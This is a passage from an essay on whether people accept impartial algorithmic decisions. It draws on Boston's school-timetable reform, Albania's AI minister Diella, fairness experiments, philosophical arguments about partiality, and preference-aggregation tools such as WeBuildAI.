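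Each of the district's school buses serves several schools in turn, so those schools need different starting times, say 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and some children have to take the earliest run. Under the old timetable, the more convenient times went disproportionately to schools in whiter and better-off areas. Most high-school students started before 8 am, though doctors advise later starts because teenagers naturally fall asleep later.

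The district turned to Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who described their method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). They used one algorithm to plan bus routes and estimate how each combination of starting times for a pair of schools would affect transport costs. A second algorithm searched for a good timetable by repeatedly changing the times of a few schools and keeping each change that was an improvement. Its objectives included lower costs and the district's other goals, which were later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children and a more even spread of the convenient times.

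District officials held public meetings and surveyed parents and staff about the times they preferred. In December 2017 the School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously for the first reform of start times in 30 years. The new timetable would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 am from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary-school students finishing after 4 pm from 33% to 15%.

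But the district had asked parents about goals and preferences, and most learned how their own school would change only when it published the new times. More than four in five schools would have changed their times, some by about two hours, and some elementary schools would have started at about 7:15. The sun rises in Boston at about that time in early January, so young children would have waited for the bus in the dark. They would also have finished early in the afternoon, so working parents would have needed to find several more hours of childcare by the following September. Parents packed meetings and signed petitions, and the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

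The view that privileged families blocked a fair reform is partly right. Schools with convenient times had the most to lose, and better-off parents usually find it easier to attend meetings and be listened to. The families of teenagers who would have gained had less reason to turn out.

Yet civil rights groups objected too, including the Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). They argued that the change would be hardest on low-income parents and parents of colour, who often can't choose their working hours. Two families given the same 7:15 start don't bear the same burden if only one can pay for afternoon care. So the timetable could spread convenient times evenly across racial groups and still be harder on poorer families. Someone who wanted *more* equality could object to the plan because it didn't account for these differences between families.

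The losses to Boston's parents were also real. The number of buses was fixed, so moving the high schools out of the early slots meant moving other schools into them. This differs from the pattern Brown and colleagues found, in which advantaged people often wrongly expect equality to harm them.

Dislike of algorithms doesn't explain much of the protest either. The district kept using the same researchers' routing algorithm, which let it run 50 fewer buses and save about $5 million a year. A 7:15 start would have been obvious to parents no matter who chose it, but they may hardly have noticed who or what was planning the bus routes.

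The Boston case shows that people who expect to lose from an impartial plan can defeat it even when officials back it unanimously. We would need a count of the objectors by income and by their old and new starting times to know how many were defending an unfair advantage, and a crowded meeting doesn't provide that. Whatever their reasons, the old timetable stayed in place, including its early starts for teenagers.

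### Albania's "incorruptible" minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI avatar called Diella to his cabinet to tackle favouritism in public contracts. He presented it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes him promising that decisions on tenders would pass from the ministries "into the hands of Diella". Few people would openly defend favouritism in awarding contracts, so impartial software should have had as good a chance of winning legitimacy here as anywhere.

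Diella's actual powers have been much more modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. In August 2026, nearly a year after the promotion, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as a plan. Rama says Diella will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate bids, and the government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how any of this will work. The government has also promised 83 AI assistants for members of parliament. According to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, they will take transcripts, brief members on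 sessions they missed and suggest responses in debates. Officials expected them to be running by the end of 2026.

In parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over Rama, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The government used a speech by the avatar to answer the objection that an AI minister was unconstitutional. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for using her face and voice without her consent, which the government denies.

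AKSHI's conduct raised a more serious doubt. In December 2025, Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* reported that anti-corruption prosecutors had accused the agency's director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders. Both were under house arrest. Rama said "we have to wait and see," according to Koha, a newspaper in Kosovo. IntelliNews reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but had indicted nobody. The prosecutors allege kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders.

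The prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If they are right, a fall in appeals would not have shown whether bidders thought the tenders were fair. Before an office treats a low number of appeals as a sign of acceptance, it should check whether appealing is safe and affordable.

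The scandal dominated coverage of Diella's first anniversary, in reports such as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama continued to defend Diella. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

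The known objections to Diella have little to do with impartiality. Members of parliament disputed its legal standing, an actor disputed the use of her face, and the investigation made people ask whether they could trust the agency running Diella. That trust would matter even if the software worked perfectly, because a corrupt official who can't bribe the software can still write a tender that only one company can win, and an impartial evaluation will then pick that company. Diella has no record of deciding tenders, so we can't yet tell from Albania whether bidders would accept an impartial AI more readily than a minister.

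### How closely behaviour follows the ratings

Most of the evidence that people rate algorithms lower comes from vignettes, short imagined situations in which participants can only say what they would do. Dietvorst and Bartels asked people how likely they were to leave an insurer that used an algorithm, but participants didn't have to act on their answers. The loan and Tetris experiments recorded real choices and real effort, though in invented roles and for small sums, while Alibaba's pickers were doing their ordinary jobs.

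In several vignette studies, people rated a human decision-maker 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations fairer than an algorithm. The pickers preferred the computer by about twice that margin. This disagreement probably comes more from the task than from the method, because Bai and colleagues also asked more than 200 Americans to imagine being pickers, and this group thought the computer fairer too. Vignettes that describe the right job can apparently predict which decision-maker people will call fairer, but they are much weaker evidence of what people will do next.

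Even the warehouse experiment doesn't prove that a sense of fairness made people work faster. The researchers randomly assigned whether a computer or a person gave out the lists, and both fairness ratings and speed were higher with the computer. Something else about the computer, such as not having a person standing there, could have raised speed separately. In the loan game, participants whose group had an advantage over the other rated the system as fairer but didn't stay in it longer.

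Perceived unfairness therefore seems to influence behaviour without reliably predicting it. The effect is probably strongest where people can vary their effort with little consequence for themselves, as hourly-paid pickers can, and weak where people decide according to their own odds, as the borrowers did. Political resistance depends less on the average fairness rating than on how many people are angry enough to organise and whether officials have to listen to them. Boston's new timetable would still have been dropped if most parents had called it fair in a survey but a few thousand others had filled the meetings.

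## Which complaints against impartiality deserve weight

Boston's officials withdrew their school timetable because parents protested. The protests explain the decision but don't justify it, since some of the objections may have been better than others. To decide which complaints to act on, an organisation needs a view about what it owes people. Some philosophers hold that nobody has a grievance over losing favouritism. Others think that people's acceptance matters, or that some favouritism is right. Critics of automated decisions worry that people accept them too easily.

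### Wanting a place and wanting others kept out

In 1970 the University of Washington's law school rejected Marco DeFunis, whose marks would have got him in if he had been black or from one of several other minorities. He sued, and his supporters compared him with Heman Sweatt, whom the University of Texas's law school had rejected in 1945 because it admitted only whites. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books in February 1976 that Texas had wronged Sweatt but Washington had not wronged DeFunis.

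Dworkin distinguished the right to equal treatment, which is a right to the same share as everyone else, such as one vote each, from the right to treatment as an equal, which is a right to the same concern and respect. Suppose one of two children is dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable. A parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine treats them equally but does not show them equal concern. Dworkin thought that applicants to law school have only the second right. The school must give each applicant's interests full weight when it chooses its criteria, but if the community gains enough, it may choose criteria that put some people at a disadvantage, as entrance exams already do to people who are bad at exams.

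Texas could have tried the same defence. An unprejudiced committee might have judged, perhaps correctly, that law firms would not hire black lawyers, or that former students would stop donating if the school admitted black students. Dworkin explained what was wrong with this defence by distinguishing personal preferences, which are about what I get, from external preferences, which are about what other people get.

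One of Dworkin's examples is a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 will do neither but prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If officials count everyone, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin called this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. If officials count only what people want for themselves, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. When an external preference, meaning one about what others should get, comes from contempt for a race, counting it makes people's chances depend on how much others respect them.

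The same reasoning applies to the 20 places. An applicant from the favoured group wants a place for herself, and her wish counts as much as the same wish in each of the other 99 applicants. Her 8-percentage-point advantage came from the decider's wish that her group should do well, which is an external preference. Once the office sets that preference aside, nothing justifies the advantage, so she has no grievance about losing it, even though the loss is real.

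Dworkin still defended Washington's preference for minority applicants, partly because he thought a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. On his argument, it is wrong to favour people because the decider or the public thinks more highly of them, but group membership can still be used to reduce an inequality. An office that wants to justify a strictly group-blind system therefore needs a further argument.

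Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, objected in a letter that welfare programmes and charity also depend on what people want for others. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that an official may defend a welfare programme by arguing that it is fair, but not merely by pointing out that most people want the poor to have it. He wrote that a programme's popularity affects its chance of acceptance but "cannot add to or detract from" its merits. This answers Winger, but officials must still work out which principles are sound, and they can get that wrong.

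The sociologist Max Weber described the kind of official who sets such preferences aside. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises the core of his model of bureaucracy as a rule-bound, impersonal and meritocratic body of public servants. They decide "without regard for persons", so a citizen's case depends on the rules and not on whether the official likes her. In *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (1922), an extract from *Economy and Society*, Weber also observed that people who want as little domination as possible support rules that protect officials from a superior's whims. For example, an official with a secure post can more easily refuse to find a job for her boss's nephew.

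Weber was describing a type of organisation, and he feared its effect on people's freedom. The philosopher John Cottingham gives a moral reason why officials should act impersonally, and Hooker quotes it with approval in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* An admissions officer who reserves a place for her friend's daughter is giving away something she holds in trust for the university, which she has no more right to do than to feed someone else's cream to her cat.

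Officials who hold places in trust have to disregard who an applicant is, but they can still consider what has happened to her. This answers the obvious objection that impersonal officials treat people as files.

### A fair rule that people resist

Tom Tyler gives a practical reason to care about acceptance. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he argued that people comply largely because they believe an authority has the right to decide, and less because they fear punishment. Willing compliance continues when nobody is watching, so an office with few enforcement powers depends on it.

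Suppose the 20 places depend on donations, and some donors withdraw in protest at the impartial rule. Favouritism gave the disfavoured group 6 places. The impartial office gives them half of whatever remains, so they gain only if more than 12 places remain. They would get 8 out of 16, but only 5 out of 10. If fewer than 12 remain, the protest has harmed the people impartiality was supposed to help, and an office that cares about them has a reason to proceed slowly.

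Dworkin's imaginary committee in Texas faced a similar threat from donors. He would not have let it exclude black applicants to avoid the threatened loss, because that loss came from prejudice. His argument is convincing when the school excludes people to protect everyone else, but it is less clear what he should say when giving in would leave the excluded group itself with more places. An office could reasonably give the donors' anger no moral weight and still ask the disfavoured applicants whether they would rather have 6 places now or a fair share of a smaller total. But each time the office gives in, people have more reason to threaten it again.

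Democratic theorists argue that people should have a say whether or not it makes them more cooperative. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to understand their own interests better than other people's. He argues that someone who imposes an answer on everyone else, even with good intentions, treats their judgement as inferior. Giving each person an equal say respects them as equals while they still disagree. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that being right about what should be done does not give anyone the right to command it. An AI system could therefore choose more fairly than any committee and still lack normative legitimacy, the right to decide.

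But majorities can vote for favouritism. Dworkin thought it plausible that most Texans after the Second World War wanted segregated law schools, even allowing for how strongly others wanted integration. Christiano can reply that his case for voting rests on people's equal standing, so it doesn't support a vote that denies some of them that standing. People can also have a right to a say without having a veto. For example, parents can have a right to argue about a school timetable before officials adopt it without having a right to keep the old one.

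Having a say is also different from accepting the result. A parent who spoke at every meeting and lost the vote may be furious, while one who never heard of the proposal may be happy with the result. In a survey of acceptance, the second parent would count as a success, though officials gave her no say.

### One thought too many

The case for partiality is easiest to see in emergencies. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) recounts his conclusion that justice would require saving the archbishop even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother. Godwin saw no "magic" in the pronoun "my" that could justify saving her instead.

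Bernard Williams considered a similar choice in his essay *Persons, Character and Morality*. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he saved her both because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations. His wife might have hoped the first reason would be enough. Williams thought attachments like this give people much of their reason for caring about anything, including morality. If morality required people to weigh these attachments as a stranger would, they might have no reason left to follow it.

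Scheffler's *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) examined the duties that people think they have as members of a family, friendship or community. On the ordinary view, a man who would have to help a stranger if only the stranger needed it may have to help his brother instead if both need help and he can help only one. McManus and colleagues' participants judged much the same way when a cousin and a stranger both needed help moving in.

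Scheffler did not aim to defend or dispute these duties in that lecture, but he later argued for them in a passage quoted by Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* He wrote that valuing a relationship for its own sake means seeing it as a source of special reasons to act for the other person. Anyone who denies that such responsibilities exist would therefore have to deny that people have good reason to value their relationships.

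The most troubling objection, which Scheffler himself set out, is made on behalf of outsiders. Three people, A, B and C, start with equal duties to one another. Then A and B join what he calls the In Group and acquire duties to put each other first. C's claims on both of them become weaker, though C still owes them as much as before. These duties give A and B a second advantage, on top of the pleasures of membership. If they are also richer than C, their duties direct help away from the person who needs it most.

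Scheffler thought that loyalty and equality both have real authority, and that people must find a way to accommodate both. Abizadeh and Gilabert argue that relationships create duties only within moral limits. A woman in an abusive marriage, for example, has no duty to serve her husband, however much she values the marriage. By the same reasoning, members of a club that existed to keep C out of work would have no duty to hire one another.

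A man may owe his wife special consideration, as in Williams's example, but it does not follow that an admissions officer owes anything extra to a stranger who belongs to her group. Scheffler notes that people have claimed special duties to fellow members of almost any group that matters to them, including gangs, so the claim alone does little to show that the duty exists. Teenagers in Tajfel's experiment even favoured others who had been grouped with them as people who overestimate the number of dots.

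### Impartial rules for partial people

The political philosopher Brian Barry showed in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) that much of this disagreement depends on where people apply impartiality. First-order impartiality means giving no extra weight to oneself or one's own people in each decision. Second-order impartiality means choosing rules that everyone could reasonably accept, whatever their position. Barry objected to moral theories that require first-order impartiality everywhere, when common sense requires it only of "judges and bureaucrats acting in their official capacities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

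An impartially chosen rule can allow partial acts. People agreeing on rules without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or whose children they will be, could accept one that lets parents spend their own time and money on their own children first, because almost everyone needs somebody to care for them in particular. Hooker adds that personal relationships are central to a good life and could not survive without partiality, and that every generation would have to repeat the huge effort of stamping it out.

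The same people would have good reason to reject a rule letting officials give public jobs to their relatives. Anyone without a relative in office would be worse off, and families can flourish without such a rule. So Weber's official and Williams's husband can both act rightly, because the official is allocating something that belongs to other people, while the husband is deciding whom to help with his own effort.

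Hooker also thinks partiality has limits even in private life. In his view, it would be wrong to give one's mother one more minute of happy life rather than give a stranger ten more years. He sees a large grey area between such cases and those where favouring a relative is clearly fine.

Williams would not be completely satisfied, because a husband who checks whether an impartially chosen rule permits the rescue still seems to have the extra thought. Barry's defenders can answer that the husband need not think of the rule at the time, as long as he could justify it if asked. Baron (1991) judges in *Impartiality and friendship* that many criticisms of impartiality miss their target because the critics confuse these levels, but that some disagreement remains. One remaining question is whether the husband acts rightly because everyone could accept the rule he follows or simply because she is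 his wife, though in practice the answer rarely changes whom he rescues.

The distinction also shows a weakness in claims that software is impartial. Hooker describes a man, Stephan, who applies rules with perfect impartiality but supports them because they benefit his own group. A computer could apply Stephan's rules even more consistently than he does. Each decision would then be impartial in one sense, but the rules would still be biased.

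### Complaints that nobody makes

People can object to such a bias only if they know about it. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective kind of power keeps people from having grievances by shaping what they notice and want. Software that seems neutral could have this effect without anyone intending it.

In the earlier example, an algorithm selects only certificate holders. If each group has 100 suitable applicants, it wrongly rejects 20 from one group and 50 from the other. Each of the 50 learns only that she lacks a certificate and that the same rule applied to everyone, both of which are true. She cannot see that the rule wrongly rejected 30 more people from her group than from the other. If a manager known for disliking her group had turned her down, she might have suspected bias and asked about it.

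Choi and Chao's finding that people take bad news better from an AI suggests this danger is real. It also makes Tyler's advice riskier to follow, because an organisation that measures success by willing compliance will have little reason to investigate a system nobody complains about.

A sceptic could answer that this is patronising, because a researcher who insists that contented people should be angry can dismiss any amount of satisfaction as a product of power. In the certificate case, the organisation can check by comparing its errors across groups, telling the rejected applicants what it found and asking them again whether they are content. If their contentment disappears, it depended on not knowing the results. Complaints can be checked in the same way. Some of the people in Brown and colleagues' experiments objected to a proposal that would have left them better off, and a clearer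 account of their chances might have removed the objection.

Even if the 50 applicants remained content, the algorithm would still reject suitable people in one group far more often than in the other. If Dworkin is right that popularity cannot add to a policy's merits, then neither can the contentment of the people it harms.

### Sorting the complaints

How strongly people feel about a complaint is a poor guide to whether it deserves weight. Dworkin pointed out that a policy is not unjust merely because the people it disadvantages feel insulted, since people who fail an entrance exam may feel insulted too. It is more useful to ask what would have to be true to justify the complaint, and what should change if it is justified.

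| Complaint | When it has weight | What it tells against |
|---|---|---|
| "I lost my edge" | Not on its own | Neither the decision nor the procedure |
| "We have a special claim" | When a promise, contribution, need or close relationship supports it under rules everyone could accept | The decision |
| "It ignored something relevant" | When the missing fact bears on what the places or goods are for | The decision, if the fact would change it; the procedure, if there was no way to raise the fact |
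| "No one asked us" | When the decider has power over people who are entitled to a say | The procedure |

People who lose an advantage may still be owed notice. A family that arranged its working hours around a convenient school timetable acted reasonably, even if the timetable was unfair to others. Officials can give that family a year to adjust without treating the old advantage as deserved.

People who lose an advantage often argue that they deserve special consideration. One test is whether they would support the same claim if they belonged to the other group. This test detects much self-interest, but it is not enough, because a sincere racist might say his rule should apply whatever his own race turned out to be. The claim also needs a reason that the people who would lose by it could accept.

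Glen Bell, a lawyer for an organisation of indigenous people in Canada's Northwest Territories, suggested in a letter to Dworkin that anyone who defends unequal treatment should have to prove that it does some good. Dworkin replied that every admissions policy treats applicants unequally, so this requirement does not favour any one policy over another. But he agreed that a school should adopt a preference only if it is itself satisfied that the preference will probably work. The same modest standard seems right for special claims, so an organisation that recognises one should be able to say what purpose it serves.

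A flawed procedure does not always produce a wrong result. If an office marked an exam correctly but refused to discuss the marks, the ranking can stand while the office improves how it treats applicants. Allocating the 20 places is different, because only the procedure can justify a choice among equally qualified applicants. If the procedure was unfair, the office may have to choose again.

### A job, a home and an heirloom

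Suppose a university starts using an AI system to rank candidates for a permanent lectureship. The old committee gave an advantage to the department's own former students, and one of them complains that it would have given her the job. She may be right, but the committee held the job in trust and had no right to give it out as a favor, so her complaint doesn't count against the decision or the procedure.

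Another candidate has taught in the department on a temporary contract, and the university promised her the permanent post if her teaching went well. A promise is the strongest kind of special claim, and it counts against the decision. If the person who made the promise lacked the authority, the university may owe her an apology and some compensation instead of the job.

A third candidate has published six papers in the six years since her doctorate, or one a year, so the system ranks her below a rival who has published five in four years, or 1.25 a year. But she spent two of her six years on parental leave, and she published 1.5 papers a year over the four she worked. If the university is trying to predict research output, the system ignored a relevant fact, and correcting for it puts her ahead. If the application form also had no place to mention leave, the procedure needs changing for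 everyone.

Candidates who say that nobody asked them have a good case for being heard about their own records, but a weaker case for helping to write the criteria. The staff and students who will work with the new lecturer have more at stake in those criteria.

Unlike the university, a baker who gives her son a Saturday job pays the wages with her own money, so Hooker's reasons for allowing partiality seem to apply to her. They would not apply to the manager of a large chain, who spends the owners' money. They also would not justify the baker in turning away every applicant of another race, since people need work to live and could not all accept a rule that let their chances depend on an employer's contempt.

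The housing case is harder. A town has 20 subsidised homes and has always put long-standing residents first. It then adopts an AI system that ignores where applicants come from. A resident who says only that he used to have a better chance has lost an advantage. But residents may also say that their community owes its homes to its own members. Here Scheffler's two sides seem most evenly matched. Neighbours depend on one another in ways that people grouped together because they overestimated dots do not. The outsiders may be poorer, though, and then putting residents first gives more to people who already have more.

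Some of the residents' reasons are stronger than membership itself. One applicant may look after her father in the next street, and another may have children settled at the local school. The system should consider these needs for anyone who has them, including an outsider whose father lives in the town. If the town built the homes with its own money, residents also have a claim to some priority because their taxes helped pay for them. That claim is much weaker if the national government paid.

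The town must also decide whom the homes are for. Hooker says that officials of a county or country should care equally about all their constituents, which requires impartiality between residents but does not settle what officials owe to people who live elsewhere. If the homes are meant for residents, putting residents first is no more favouritism than a charity for the blind helping blind people. If they are meant for whoever in the region needs them most, it is right to ignore where applicants live. Under Dworkin's distinction, a resident's wish for a home counts, but his wish that no outsiders move in does not, however many of his neighbours share it.

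The complaint "No one asked us" has more force here than in the hiring case, because a council governs its residents and they cannot easily go elsewhere. If the council changed the rule without consulting anyone, it treated them badly even if the new rule is better. But the change also affects outsiders on the waiting list, who have no vote in the town. A council that consults only residents will probably hear a lot about special claims and very little about the people those claims would exclude. Democratic theory has no agreed way to decide who should be included in the decision, and a vote among the residents cannot settle that question fairly.

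In the family case, a father asks an AI system to help him divide his possessions between his two sons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler version, in which a parent must give an heirloom to either Bill or Phil. A coin toss would be impartial, but if the parent has repeatedly promised the heirloom to Phil, a toss would ignore the promise, and Phil's complaint would count against the result. Bill has no such complaint if he merely expected to get more because he was the favourite. But an equal split of the money may ignore something relevant if Bill gave up work for three years to nurse their mother.

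Neither son has much reason to object that he wasn't consulted. The possessions are the father's, and he isn't governing his sons when he gives his property away, though he might avoid a quarrel by talking to them first. But if he died without a will, the property would belong to both sons. If one of them then handed the division to software, the other could fairly object to the procedure even if he thought the split was right.

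An AI would be making Godwin's mistake if it extended its impartiality to everyone in the town and advised the father to leave the heirloom to whichever neighbour would enjoy it most. Rules that everyone could accept would let him prefer his sons, but they might not let him leave his sons ten rented flats. *Parental partiality and justice* (Seglow, 2017) describes two ways of limiting what parents may do for their children. One is to protect only what a valuable relationship between parent and child requires, which might include a grandfather's watch but probably not the flats. The other is to build limits, which could include the demands of equality, into parental partiality itself. A neighbour's child who will inherit nothing has a serious complaint under either approach, but it concerns inheritance law and taxes, for which the father isn't responsible.

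## Who sets the rule, and whether it may include some favouritism

A council or admissions office that asks people what they want still has to turn their answers into a rule that software can follow. If it ignores the answers, people may reject the result, but if it copies answers that favour people's own group, the software will favour that group too.

### Dividing the chores

Spliddit, a free website, divided rent, chores, goods or credit using algorithms with mathematical proofs of fairness. Each user privately entered how much they valued each item, and the site calculated who got what. Its rent division was "envy-free", meaning that nobody should prefer someone else's room at that person's rent.

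In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) asked people how fair their results seemed. In late 2015, 55 people used the site in groups of two to five. On average, they rated the fairness of their own share 5.04 out of 7 and that of the whole group's division 4.95. But 30% rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's division that low.

In interviews, about two-thirds of participants said a fair division had to be roughly even, whereas the algorithms were designed to satisfy each person's preferences. Spliddit's design also assumed that everyone wanted the best deal for themselves. Some participants wanted to give way to someone who was older, short of money or keener on an item, but the site had no way to record that. Others struggled to express their feelings as numbers. Someone who disliked dusting might claim they would rather cook ten times than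 dust once, which skewed the result for everybody.

In spring 2016, Lee and Baykal had 103 people clean up a laboratory kitchen. About half of them used Spliddit's algorithm to divide the chores, and the rest had up to ten minutes to divide them by discussion. People rated the fairness of their own share 6 after a discussion and 4.76 after using the algorithm. They also thought discussion produced a fairer division for the group as a whole. The paper gives the algorithm's average on that question as 4, with a standard error of 4.31. An error that large is impossible on a seven-point scale with 50 people, so 4.31 may be the average.

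About a quarter of those who talked compromised for the others' sake, such as by taking the dishes because nobody else would. Discussion let them see what others wanted, argue for a different idea of fairness and refuse a bad deal, while Spliddit kept everyone's entries private. The gap of 1.24 points is therefore weak evidence about machines as such, because a stranger who collected secret ballots and announced a division might have done just as badly.

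Discussion has its own bias. People who tended to lead groups thought discussion produced a much fairer result for the group than the algorithm did, but people with little influence saw hardly any difference. A favoured group that is used to being listened to could like discussion for the same reason. A ten-minute discussion also can't settle which of 100 applicants should get 20 places.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

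In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give a larger community a say by building a model of each participant's views and letting the models vote. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, often choosing whoever was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations.

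The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, food donors and people from recipient organisations. The researchers used earlier interviews to pick eight factors that people thought should matter, including travel time, the local poverty rate and how recently an organisation had received food. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose one from each pair. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave each factor. It could then score any recipient by multiplying the recipient's figure for each factor by that factor's weight and adding the results.

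Participants could also write their own scoring rule. The 15 who finished every stage compared the rule they wrote with the one learned from their choices, and ten preferred the learned one. The method affected what people seemed to want. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the learned rule because she found it more practical.

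For each donation, every model ranks all the recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings by giving points for each place and adding them up. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. All but one participant thought some groups' votes should count for more. On average, they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Once the rankings are combined, a human dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

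Lee and colleagues (2019) tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

| | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
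| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without making drives longer. But the simulation did not allow recipients to turn down food or volunteers to decline trips.

Every participant said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the participants had volunteered and spent months with the researchers, and there was no comparison group. One participant said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust the people building it. A volunteer also called it fair, but trusted the charity less once she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty. The researchers don't report how the recipients who stood to lose donations felt about it.

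The people who ate the food had no vote. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them, partly because the charity had no contact details for the people themselves. Projects in homeless services have made different choices about whom to consult. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) cites a 2020 system that learned policymakers' preferences between efficiency and fairness in allocating housing. It also cites 2024 workshops in which homeless people and service providers discussed the failures of an algorithm already in use.

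### When the voters disagree

The charity's participants mostly agreed about what mattered. When voters each favour their own group instead, the method of combining their views can make favouritism worse. Suppose an office asks people how many extra points applicants should get for belonging to the decider's group. If 60% answer plus 1 and 40% answer minus 1, the average is plus 0.2. The 100 applicants are otherwise equal, so 0.2 points puts all 50 members of the group ahead of everybody else, and the group takes all 20 places, compared with 14 under the old, biased decider.

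Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, looked for a method that represents minorities in proportion to their numbers. If a share of the voters holds some view, their standard requires the final ranking to agree with that view on at least that share of comparisons between two candidates. They treat the weights each voter gives to the candidates' characteristics as an arrow, and choose the arrow with the smallest total of squared angles to all the voters' arrows, with larger groups counting for more. They prove that this "angular mean" meets their standard over many decisions if the candidates' characteristics are spread evenly in every direction.

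They also tried it on survey data, including the food charity's. With all the factors included, voters agreed so much that the choice of method made little difference. They then kept only the two factors that divided people most. Among people choosing between kidney patients, the ordinary average gave the worst-served voter 0.3 times their due, compared with 3.3 times under the angular mean.

This would not solve the office's problem. When applicants differ only in their group, any fixed scoring rule must give everyone in a group the same score, so it either puts one whole group first or leaves everything to a tie-break. A more flexible method could divide the places between the two camps in proportion to their number of voters. That would still leave favouritism in place, shared between the camps, and people without a vote would have nobody to favour them.

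Preferences also change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who chose between imaginary kidney patients in at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to use fewer factors over time, while others varied for no clear reason. A model built from one session could turn a lapse of attention into a rule that affects thousands of people, so an office should ask people more than once before relying on their answers.

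### Filtering out favouritism

An office could refuse to let people vote for their own group. Dworkin's argument for disregarding wishes about what other people get would support this, and WeBuildAI already did it to a small extent. The researchers left out recipient organisations' addresses and types, such as shelter or food pantry, because these details might hint at clients' race, gender or age and invite biased answers. They also suggest limiting participation by "public reason", which requires the algorithm's behaviour to rest on principles everyone could accept.

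Removing the group label still leaves traits that correlate with group. In the earlier certificate example, 40 of 50 applicants from one group would hold the certificate, compared with 25 of 50 from the other. If voters insist on the certificate and the office draws 20 names at random from the 65 holders, the first group can expect 12.3 places and the other 7.7, though nobody has mentioned groups. Some voters may sincerely think the certificate matters. The office would have to test that by checking whether holders do better once they are in.

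Lee and colleagues doubt that people could manipulate their system, since each model votes on many unpredictable decisions. This unpredictability makes it hard to secure a particular donation, but someone could still favour the same group every time. A recipient in a poor area need only exaggerate the importance of poverty, and its model will favour poor areas whenever food arrives.

A filter that removes people's wishes about what others get can also remove too much. Spliddit's users minded that the site ignored wishes such as letting an older housemate skip the mopping. The office could let people give up their own claim in someone else's favour, but not give away a third person's. For example, an applicant could withdraw to improve a friend's chances, but could not vote to lower a stranger's.

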